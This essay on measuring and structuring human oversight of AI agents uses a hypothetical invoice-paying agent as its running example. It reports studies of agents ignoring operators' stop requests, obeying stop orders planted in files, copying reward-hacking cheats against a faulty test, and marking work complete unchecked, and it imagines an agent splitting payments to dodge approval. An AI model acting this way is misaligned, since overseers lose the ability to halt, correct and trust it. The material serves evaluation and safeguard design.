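Any single score for control needs a rule for combining its parts. Suppose an invoice agent scores 0.9 for the range of reasons it responds to, 0.9 for reliability and 0.9 for its owner's understanding, but 0 for time, because payments settle before anyone can stop them. Another agent scores 0.6 on all four.

| Rule | Agent with no time to intervene | Agent with 0.6 throughout |
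|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0 | 0.13 |

The mean ranks the agent that leaves no time to intervene ahead, while the other two rules rank it last. Arithmetic cannot settle which rule is right, because each rests on a different assumption about control.

Averaging the components lets strength in one make up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. That is plausible for small differences, but it would let an owner who can't stop anything make up for that by being very well informed.

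Taking the minimum as the overall score assumes that nothing makes up for the weakest component. It also assumes that the scales are comparable, so that 0.6 for time is as bad as 0.6 for understanding. Every figure except the lowest is ignored. The drones' score of 0.58 was the belief measure alone and would have been the same if every drone had obeyed at once, although Sahoo says it reflected the compound effect of false beliefs and a half-obeyed order.

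Multiplying the component scores makes sense if each component has an independent chance of holding and control fails when any one of them fails. A zero for any component then gives zero overall. But the result also depends on how many components the list has. Four components of 0.9 give 0.66, and splitting one of them into two components of 0.9 lowers this to 0.59, although nothing about the agent has changed.

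All three rules may be wrong to treat time as a necessary link, because it is often a backup. Suppose the agent stops 90% of the payments it should stop, and during a one-day hold the owner catches half of those it misses. Together they stop 95%. Without the hold, the agent would still stop 90%, so a control score of zero is too low. Calvert makes the related point that redundancy, or built-in safeguards, can increase the degree of control. The gain is smaller if the safeguards fail together, for example when a well-forged invoice fools both the agent and the owner.

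A single number is most useful when software must react within seconds, as with the drones, or when a firm wants to follow one agent over time without changing the rule. A profile that lists each component separately is better for choosing or repairing an agent, because it shows what to fix and doesn't force a ranking on agents like Swift and Steady. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses behavioural measures, questionnaires and qualitative evidence from drivers to compare two ways of dividing control between driver and car. Separate measures matter here because a driver can feel in control of a car that would not respond in time.

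The owner can add minimum levels to a profile. She might require that the agent catch at least 99% of changed account numbers, that payments over £1,000 take at least a day to settle, and that she be able to predict what it will do with ten test invoices. An agent that fails any of these requirements gets no access to the bank account, however high its average score. Among those that pass, she can choose according to what her firm most needs.

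## Measuring responsiveness by changing the reasons

The joinery owner has decided that her agent must catch at least 99% of changed account numbers before it may use the firm's bank account. She can't judge this from its record, because a small firm sees very few such changes in a year, so she will have to make some up. She can copy a real bill from the timber merchant, change only the account number, and give the agent both versions. If it reliably pays the original and holds the copy, it is responding to the account number.

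An experiment can test the tracking conditionals by changing one reason or fact, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes as it should. Someone has to specify the right action for each version beforehand, because otherwise any change in behaviour could pass for responsiveness. Each version also needs several runs, since a difference between two single runs may be chance.

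### A cyclist and a double solid line

*CARE Drive*, a method that researchers at Delft published in February 2026, applies this test to vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text and can recommend what a car should do. The test case comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time on a narrow road because double solid yellow lines forbade crossing into the other lane, which was empty. In earlier research, a clear majority of experts on automated vehicles recommended overtaking despite the law.

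Each model received a simulated view from the driver's seat, with a description of speeds and distances, and chose whether to overtake the cyclist or stay behind. The baseline instructions described only the model's role. The other version added 13 categories of human reason, drawn from interviews with experts. Five concerned the journey: safety, traffic law, efficiency, comfort and the environment. Five were social: fairness, appropriate behaviour, local culture, acceptance by other people and interaction with them. The last three were about staying alert and ready, keeping control throughout, and handing it over. These instructions always put avoiding physical harm first and required the model to weigh the other reasons against each other. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano, each made the choice 30 times per setting, after the car had followed the cyclist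 for 24 seconds.

Without the reasons, no model overtook even once. With them, the number of overtakes in 30 runs depended on the model and on how the prompt told it to think:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing the two options in turn | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The added text clearly changed the decision. But it included all 13 reasons at once, so this comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The comparison also lacked a control text of similar length on another subject. An instruction to weigh the rules against other things may work mainly as permission to break them.

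The next stage varied the facts instead. It used GPT-4.1 with the prompt that compares the options, and put an oncoming car in the picture. The researchers varied how far away that car was, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. That made 120 combinations and 3,600 decisions. A statistical model fitted to the results gives these chances of overtaking when one factor changes from the starting point:

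| Situation | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming car 1.7 seconds away | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| A car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded strongly to the safety margin and fairly strongly to the car behind. Its response to the hurried passenger was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Following time had no detectable effect, but this may be partly because every following time they tested was longer than 10 seconds, which they set as the point where cyclists become uncomfortable.

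The most worrying result is that the limit on explanations nearly eliminated overtaking in this stage, even though the limit is no reason for or against overtaking. This may be because a short answer leaves a model less room to weigh the reasons, but that would not make the result less worrying.

Averages also hide cases where the same factor has opposite effects. In an earlier check with no limit on explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook in 23 of 30 runs when the road was empty, but in only 12 of 30 when a car was waiting behind. When there was an oncoming car, a car behind made overtaking more likely. It is hard to think of a reason a driver would have for responding to a car behind in these opposite ways.

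These models date from 2025, and newer ones were already available when the researchers wrote, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well current models would drive. The method should stay useful for longer because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

The researchers disclaim any causal relationship between reasons and decisions. That seems too modest in one respect, since they set the inputs themselves and changing the text did change the decisions. But they cannot show whether the model used a reason in anything like the way a person would. Its explanations do not settle this, because in all 360 that the researchers checked, the model acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal, whether or not it went on to cross it.

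### Agreement with experts

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 and its prompt for the second stage because that combination agreed best with the experts. But a program that always overtook would have agreed with the experts 30 times out of 30 in the calibration scene, without responding to anything. Agreement in one situation therefore doesn't show responsiveness, which concerns how answers change between situations.

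A model might also respond consistently to a reason and still reach decisions that most experts reject. For example, it might always treat a passenger's hurry as a reason for extra care. It would be responding to the reason but giving it the wrong weight, or perhaps counting it in the wrong direction.

In a better test, the experts would decide both versions of every pair, and the tester would then check whether the model's decision changes where theirs does. The joinery owner can do this without experts, because the reasons are hers. Before running the test, she writes down which action she would want in each version. If she would accept either action, as with the merchant and the sole trader competing for the same cash, she should leave the pair out.

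### What felt control shows

Asking people whether they feel in control would be much easier. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), Ashwin George and colleagues compared what 24 drivers felt with what they did. In a virtual-reality simulator, the drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h while automation helped them steer.

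In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation can push on the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation gives way completely when the driver pushes hard enough, and starts to take over again about a second after the driver lets go. Each driver made four runs in each of these two modes and one run without automation. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and the driver had to intervene to avoid hitting him.

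After each run, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, most of them based on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. Ratings of "sufficient control" covered ability and authority. Ratings of feeling understood by the car, understanding it and working together with it covered compatible pictures of the task. Ratings of feeling responsible covered the link to a person who is aware of their responsibility. No statement covered the moral operating domain, because it was the same in both modes.

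George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and these ratings, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Slower reactions to the failure were significantly associated with higher ratings for control, the opposite of what the team had predicted. After a strict correction for 15 tests, the result about steering conflict would remain significant but the one about reaction time would not, so the latter may be a fluke. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and were students or researchers at one university.

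The car followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to any driver, so low resistance in the steering wheel was enough to make people feel understood. An invoice agent could give its owner the same feeling by agreeing with whatever she says and never asking her a question.

Felt control is still worth measuring. Drivers could report where the automation interfered with their driving, such as through abrupt takeovers or forces against their intentions. They also rated shared control more favourably, and in that mode they reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin to the motorcyclist. George and colleagues treat the comparison of ratings as exploratory.

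Measuring the tracing condition may require asking people. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation that includes the simulator study, concludes that behavioural data can capture parts of tracking but are not enough to infer tracing. Even high ratings are limited evidence of tracing. Drivers in both modes felt responsible, having been told to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. This shows that they accepted responsibility, but not that they had a fair chance to exercise it.

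### A test for the invoice agent

In a hypothetical test, the joinery owner prepares 200 pairs of invoices. In 100 pairs, a relevant reason changes, such as whether the supplier's account number is new or whether the goods arrived. In the other 100, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the logo or the greeting in the email.

When a relevant reason changes, the agent changes its action correctly in 82 pairs. When an irrelevant detail changes, it changes its action in 6. This gives two measures and a combined score:

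- Sensitivity = 82/100 = 0.82
- Stability = 94/100 = 0.94
- Score = 0.82 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.76

Subtracting 1 gives a score of 0 to an agent whose changes have nothing to do with the reasons. If an agent switched at random in 30% of all pairs, its sensitivity would be 0.30 and its stability 0.70, so it would score 0. An agent that never switched or always switched would also score 0. Medical researchers rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, called Youden's index.

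A score of 0.76 looks respectable until the owner separates the 82 correct changes by reason:

| What changed | Correct changes |
|---|---|
| The goods never arrived | 25 of 25 |
| The firm had already paid the invoice | 25 of 25 |
| Payment would use up the wage money | 25 of 25 |
| The account number was new | 7 of 25 |

For changed account numbers alone, sensitivity is 0.28 and, with the same stability, the score falls to 0.22. This is the weakness that cost the firm £4,180. Sensitivity should therefore be reported separately for each reason that matters.

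An agent that misses one case in ten would still pass 25 independent tests about 7% of the time, so even a perfect score on 25 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. To be 95% confident that the agent catches at least 99% of changed account numbers, the owner would need 299 pairs without a miss. A short program could produce them, but they should cover different suppliers and layouts, because 299 pairs made from one timber bill would mostly show how the agent handles that bill.

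She should also run some invoices twice without changing anything. If the agent switches its decision in about 6 of 100 such pairs, its 6 switches on irrelevant details may be ordinary randomness. If it never switches between identical runs, the logos or greetings are affecting the payments.

Deciding what counts as irrelevant can be difficult. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how models assign blame in personal dilemmas, separates surface changes from persuasive additions. A verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. A verdict that changes after a persuasive remark is added could reflect either new evidence or susceptibility to framing. An email saying "I can't pay my rent until you pay me" raises the same question for the invoice agent. Under the owner's agenda, a sole trader's hardship is a reason to pay sooner, so she might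 want the agent to respond to it. But fraudsters can write such emails too, and hardship is never a reason to trust a new account number. Because the sentence is relevant to when the agent pays but not to which account it pays, she needs a separate test pair for each decision.

### Changing the request halfway through

Reasons also change after an agent has started work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

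Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on simulated websites. The user's opening request was incomplete, mistaken or overloaded with detail. About 60% of the way through each task, a message added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. Because an agent can sometimes reach the right result without responding to the update, the same agents also worked without the message and were still scored against the final request.

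When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. It completed 91 tasks with the message and 22 without it. The message turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure. The agent plainly responded to the message, but it still failed 74 tasks even with it. The models are about a year old, and current ones may well do better.

In a task about travel times, the user added that the journey started from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent never properly replaced the old starting address in the form, so it reported a comparison based on that address. This kind of failure is particularly relevant to payments, because an invoice agent could acknowledge a corrected amount while the payment form still holds the old one. A test therefore has to check the payment itself as well as the agent's reply.

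Two benchmarks from October 2026 extend the idea to code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives agents the same final task all at once, in steps, or in steps with the user reporting problems along the way. The starting code and the final checks stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the user delegates the work. *SWE-Shift* (2026) makes 12 families of changes to the agent's surroundings while it works. In one family, a colleague edits the code the agent is changing, and the agent must finish its task without undoing the colleague's work. In another, the agent must apply a correction and retain it while completing the original goal.

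### Orders to stop

An order to stop is the simplest change to an instruction. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to run a routine server check and sent an order to halt after they had run one or two commands. The order arrived as a message in the conversation in half the trials, and at the end of the output from the agent's own command in the other half.

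Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, acknowledged the order in all 20 trials where it came as a message and in none of the 20 where it came in the output. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials. The models failed to track a fact when they missed the order, and failed to act on a reason when they acknowledged it but carried on. A more prominent message might help with the first failure but would not help with the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials in the same set-up.

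Newer models comply with stop requests far more often. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded sessions of software work at various points, inserted one of six stop requests, and recorded what the agent did next. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on sessions from *SWE-chat*. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, from the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

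Some agents kept working even after confirming the signature. On the SWE-chat sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed it, so doubt about the sender cannot explain them. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One stop request mentioned that the agent had used 95% of its budget, and the model Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

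An agent should obey its operator's stop requests but ignore orders that appear in the material it reads, just as the invoice agent should ignore an order printed on an invoice. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding stop requests in files and query results that agents read during their work. The table compares these trials with trials of ordinary stop requests on the same benchmark. Neither kind of request had a signature for the agents to check. The last column uses the same calculation as the invoice test.

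| Model | Complied with an ordinary request | Ignored a planted request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.3% | 27 of 32 | 0.78 |
| Fable 5 | 77.0% | 31 of 32 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.3% | 20 of 32 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 27 of 32 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 52.5% | 32 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.7% | 17 of 32 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 6 of 32 | 0.15 |

The scores are rough because they count every response not classed as non-compliant as compliance, and because each model received only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording. Still, they show that a test of obedience alone would be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 96% of ordinary requests, nearly the best result, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones. Qwen looks stable because it often ignored both ordinary and planted requests.

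A signature check makes the choice less stark because the agent can then verify who is giving the order, which it needed to know and previously could not. With a check available, Fable 5's non-compliance on this benchmark fell from 23.0% to zero. For an order that must never fail, Munirathinam tested a program outside the model that ended the session as soon as a halt signal appeared. It worked in all 120 trials.

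An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts built on the standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher on average, and those built on real SWE-chat sessions scored 0.79. The owner's invented invoices should therefore look like her ordinary post and preferably arrive mixed in with it.

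### The same agent in company

All these tests examine one agent at a time, but agents increasingly read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see what difference that makes. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Agents could cheat by writing code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

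When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. All agents in this comparison used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and worked under the same rule.

Agents also cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents also quite often copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and get a method from the cheat itself. The agents had the rule in writing, and it still applied after a teammate succeeded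 by breaking it, although a person might also infer from accepted work that nobody enforces a rule. By the standard of the invoice test, the agents lacked stability.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no submission carried a label. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

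The effect varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the large networks. Because most of the experiments used a single model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases, the 94% doesn't estimate how often deployed agents break rules. It does show that a model can pass a test alone and fail nearly the same test after reading a colleague's file.

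Earlier work in the same conversation can have a similar effect. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. The joinery owner should therefore start each invoice pair in a new conversation, or one result may affect the next.

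She should also repeat the test with the records her agent will read at work. Suppose a second agent pays the firm's fuel bills, and both agents write to the same payment log. One entry shows a payment to a new account number, marked "accepted" because the bank processed it. If her agent holds payments to changed account numbers when the log is empty but makes them after reading that entry, its score from the empty-log test does not apply to her firm.

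## Sorting actions into approval tiers, and changing an agent's tier

The joinery owner can now test which reasons her agent responds to, but she still has to decide what to let it do. She can set permissions separately for each kind of action, letting the agent read mail freely, for example, but requiring it to ask before paying a new account. Most earlier thinking assigned a single level of autonomy to a whole system.

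### From autonomy levels to the user's role

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level a person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At level 10 the computer does everything and may not report what it did. Today's software agents have settings that are almost the same as levels 5 and 6.

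Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to work without its user. They name five levels after the role left to the user. For the invoice agent, the roles would look like this:

- Operator: the owner plans the work and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as drafting one payment.
- Collaborator: she and the agent share the planning and the work, and she can take over any part of it.
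- Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks for her preferences, such as which suppliers to pay first. She can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- Approver: the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants her to sign off something consequential.
- Observer: she can read the log and switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. This finds the least help the agent needs, which depends largely on how capable it is, so the test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability.

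A single level is also too coarse for the owner, who is happy to be an observer while the agent reads mail but wants to be an approver when it pays a new account. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should recognise a consequential action if the user has not listed such actions.

The debate over autonomous weapons faced the same difficulty. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Autonomy in weapons systems and its meaningful human control*, argue that the right standard of control depends on a weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its task, so no single standard suits all weapons. Under one of their sample rules, a weapon that only defends against objects, such as incoming missiles, in a well-structured setting does not need human approval for each shot, but people must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. They propose stricter control as the default,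 which only an agreement among states can relax. The owner could likewise start every action at "ask first" and relax the rule for one kind of action at a time.

### Act, notify or ask

A common scheme for software agents sorts actions into three approval tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a version in which the agent carries out low-risk actions freely. For actions in the middle tier, it notifies the user, who has 30 seconds to cancel. For the rest, it waits for approval.

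If the user doesn't respond, a middle-tier action goes ahead after she is notified, but a top-tier action doesn't, because it needs her approval. The middle tier therefore gives her control only if she notices the notification before the time to cancel runs out. Thirty seconds may be enough for a programmer watching a screen, but the joinery owner, who is often on a building site, would need closer to a day.

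Approval options differ between products. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions offers only a choice between allowing and denying an action. Administrators of the programming tool Cursor can choose to allow an action, warn about it, require an extra verification step or deny it. The coding agent Devin lets users attach comments when they review its plan, an option that would suit an owner who wants to pay only half an invoice now.

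Deny rules work best when they are separate from the tiers and checked before them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the deny rules first, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending whatever is left to a person. Suppose one rule lets the invoice agent edit any file in the firm's accounts folder and another forbids it to edit the reconciliation script, which is in that folder. If the software checks the permissive rule first, the agent can rewrite the script. Sending the remaining actions to a person also lets the owner decide on actions that nobody anticipated.

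*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents help scientists run computing jobs, sorts actions partly by location. Without approval, the agent can read, and it can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory or submits a job. The developers added the location rule after trying the system, because a file elsewhere might contain the agent's own permission settings. The reconciliation script needs the same protection, because it checks the invoice agent's payments.

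### Judging an action by its worst risk

Most schemes sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much harm they could do. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which agents browse the web, open files and write code, uses a language model to assess both factors before an action runs. The model's instructions require human approval for purchases, for sending email and in doubtful cases, but not for an ordinary web search.

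Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security for AI agents, score three risks: the confidentiality of the data involved, the irreversibility of the action, and its scope, meaning how far the effects could spread. Their rule is to take the highest:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

For an agent that spends money, cost is a natural fourth criterion. The rule takes the highest score because a low risk on one criterion doesn't offset a high risk on another. For example, deleting the only copy of last year's invoices costs nothing and reveals nothing, but nobody can undo it. If the rule averaged the scores, the zeros for cost and disclosure would make the deletion look less risky.

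The table applies the rule to ten actions of the invoice agent, with invented scores from 0 to 3. For undoing, 0 means there is nothing to undo and 3 means nobody can undo the harm. This scale follows the four classes of reversibility in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. A cost score of 1 means up to £500, 2 means up to £5,000, and 3 means more. If an action's highest score is 0 or 1, the agent acts freely. If it is 2, the agent notifies the owner and waits a day. If it is 3, the agent asks first.

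| Action | Undoing | Reach | Confidentiality | Cost | Highest | Mean | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an incoming invoice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Act freely |
| Add a line to the draft monthly report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Act freely |
| Ask a known supplier for an order number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Act freely |
| Pay £180 to a familiar account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Act freely |
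| Move five small payments to next Monday | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Notify |
| Pay £2,350 to a familiar account | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | Notify |
| Pay £7,200 to a familiar account | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Ask first |
| Pay £90 to a new account | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | Ask first |
| Email the payroll file to the accountant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Ask first |
| Edit the reconciliation script | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Blocked |

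If an action's risk is the mean of its scores, a £90 payment to an unknown account is no riskier than a £2,350 payment to the ironmonger, and editing the script is no riskier than moving five payments to Monday. Taking the maximum instead puts the £90 payment and the script edit in the highest class. The owner's agenda forbids any edit to the script, so a deny rule stops that action before the tiers apply.

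Scoring email takes judgement. Shi and colleagues give sending an email as an example of the most irreversible kind of action, since nobody can unsend it. If the owner scored every email that way, the agent would interrupt her each time it needed to ask for a missing order number. The table instead scores an email by whether anyone could undo the harm. A second email can correct a mistaken question but can't retrieve a payroll file. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. A ten-line table is probably manageable for a firm of nine people.

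Taking the maximum ignores how moderate risks add up. An action that scores 2 on all four counts goes in the same tier as one that scores 2 on one count and lower on the rest. The owner could move an action up a tier when it has three or more scores of 2.

Shi and colleagues also let the tier depend on how the agent came to propose the action. They divide a score for trust in the agent's information and plan by the action's risk. If the ratio is high, the agent acts; if it is middling, the agent asks; and if it is low, the software refuses. They apply this to reports from December 2025 that services such as WeChat and Alipay had frozen the accounts of many people using the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in agent. The agent had tapped the screen faster than any human could while trying to buy tickets and sale items, so the services mistook its users for bots. The phone had checked only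 that users had granted the agent control of the screen. Shi and colleagues give the agent's plan a low trust score because of the tapping, and get a ratio of 0.2, below the safety threshold of 1.2.

They chose those scores knowing the outcome, so the case illustrates the rule but doesn't test it. The idea is still useful to the owner. A £180 payment to a familiar account could go through without approval if the invoice matches an order, but need approval if the request came from an unknown email address.

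### Forty small payments

Even a well-made table applies to actions one at a time. Suppose the owner lets the agent pay familiar accounts up to £500 at a time without telling her. In one month it makes 40 payments of £450, each within the limit, and £18,000 leaves the bank without her being told. The agent might have split large invoices to avoid waiting for approval, or a supplier might have billed the firm twice a day for deliveries that never came.

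*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is allowed, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Even a more accurate checker would miss this if it saw only one purchase at a time. The four payments that used up the joinery's wage money had the same structure.

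A limit on each payment does not limit the total, because an agent that may pay up to L each time can move n × L in n payments, and nothing restricts n. The owner therefore also needs a limit on the total over a period, chosen according to how often she reads the log. Suppose she allows £1,500 of unannounced payments in any seven days and reads the log every 28 days. At most 4 × £1,500 = £6,000 can leave between readings. If she could bear to lose only £3,000, she should halve the limit or read the log every fortnight. Once the agent reaches the limit, further payments can move to the "ask first" tier, so that honest suppliers still get paid.

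The running total has to include money the agent has committed but not yet sent. Otherwise the agent could start five payments at once, and each would appear to fit within the remaining budget. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, counts these reservations in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. It also approves a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it. This makes it easy to add a special allowance for one supplier, but it also lets a generous temporary policy override a strict permanent one. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. The owner could also set one overall spending limit that no other policy can relax.

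Delegation could also defeat the total if each helper agent had a fresh allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for connecting agents, prevents this by taking a helper's budget out of the budget of the agent that delegates to it. If the invoice agent has £1,500 and gives £400 to an agent that pays fuel bills, it keeps £1,100. Because of a bug, an early version accepted negative amounts, so the invoice agent could have handed over minus £400 and ended up with £1,900. The developers have since fixed this.

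Kurady and colleagues describe other ways in which a series of correct steps can break a rule. One is threshold laundering, in which the software checks an amount against a limit too early. For example, an insurer's policy sends any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software checks the account at $210,000 and lets it through, but a later document adds $75,000. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if it compared an invoice of £4,800 with the £5,000 limit and the supplier then added £400 for delivery. Checking the amount again just before payment would prevent this.

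Authority creep occurs when software's earlier steps change the information used to decide whether a person must review a case. An insurer wants a person to review any account with three or more material exceptions. One account has four. The software corrects an address, removes an apparent duplicate and classifies a difference in floor area as immaterial, which leaves one. Each decision is reasonable and within the software's authority, but together they keep the account from reaching a reviewer. The same could happen if the owner asked to see any invoice with three warnings but let the agent clear warnings itself. Exceptions and warnings should be counted from the original documents. These insurance cases are invented, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

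Limits can also apply to totals that don't involve money. A limit of two outside readers per confidential file, for example, would have required the research group's secretary agent to ask before forwarding the unpublished manuscript a third time.

### Permissions that an agent earns

After a few good months, the owner may want to loosen the rules. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose doing this separately for each skill, so an agent could pay familiar suppliers alone while still only drafting replies to complaints. The agent first observes, then drafts work in isolation, then proposes actions for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

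After the first drafts, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. An agent moves up only if:

1. its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
2. the rate is at or below a set limit;
3. enough of its outputs reach a pass mark, if a validated quality score exists;
4. a person authorises the promotion.

Demotion happens automatically if the correction rate rises above another limit, or if the agent's requests become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet all the conditions again.

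Suppose the invoice agent proposes payments in batches of 50, and the owner corrects 6, 4, 3 and then 1. Its correction rate has fallen from 12% to 2%, so it qualifies under a limit of 5%, though she can still refuse. However, 50 payments is a small sample, and an agent with a true rate of 9% would do at least this well in about one batch in 20. An agent that needed no corrections in any of the four batches would also fail the first condition, because its rate would not have fallen. An exception for perfect batches would fix that.

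Treating promotion and demotion differently makes sense because an unnecessary demotion gives the owner some extra clicks, while an unwarranted promotion could cost her thousands of pounds. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) likewise lets only a person raise a skill's level, while a simple program may lower it after a serious failure. No agent can edit the field that records the level. The paper also includes a stage in which the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample.

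That stage addresses a weakness in Weber and Taneja's scheme. Once an agent acts alone and its supervisor steps in only for exceptions, fewer people are looking for mistakes, so the correction rate can fall even if the agent makes just as many. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that even before promotion, a low rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting known errors from time to time. If the owner catches only 4 of 10 planted errors, a correction rate of 2% suggests a true error rate nearer 5%. Their small pilot used another model to score the quality of an agent's written output, but did not test whether agents promoted under the rule stay reliable.

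A record made up of the agent's own reports would be even weaker. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents, all from one developer. After editing code, the agents marked 322 tasks as complete, but in 186 cases nothing had checked the work between the edit and the mark. The unchecked work may still have been fine. Khan and Kumar propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents, and above the lowest levels an agent must supply independent evidence for what it reports.

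### A ceiling that no record can raise

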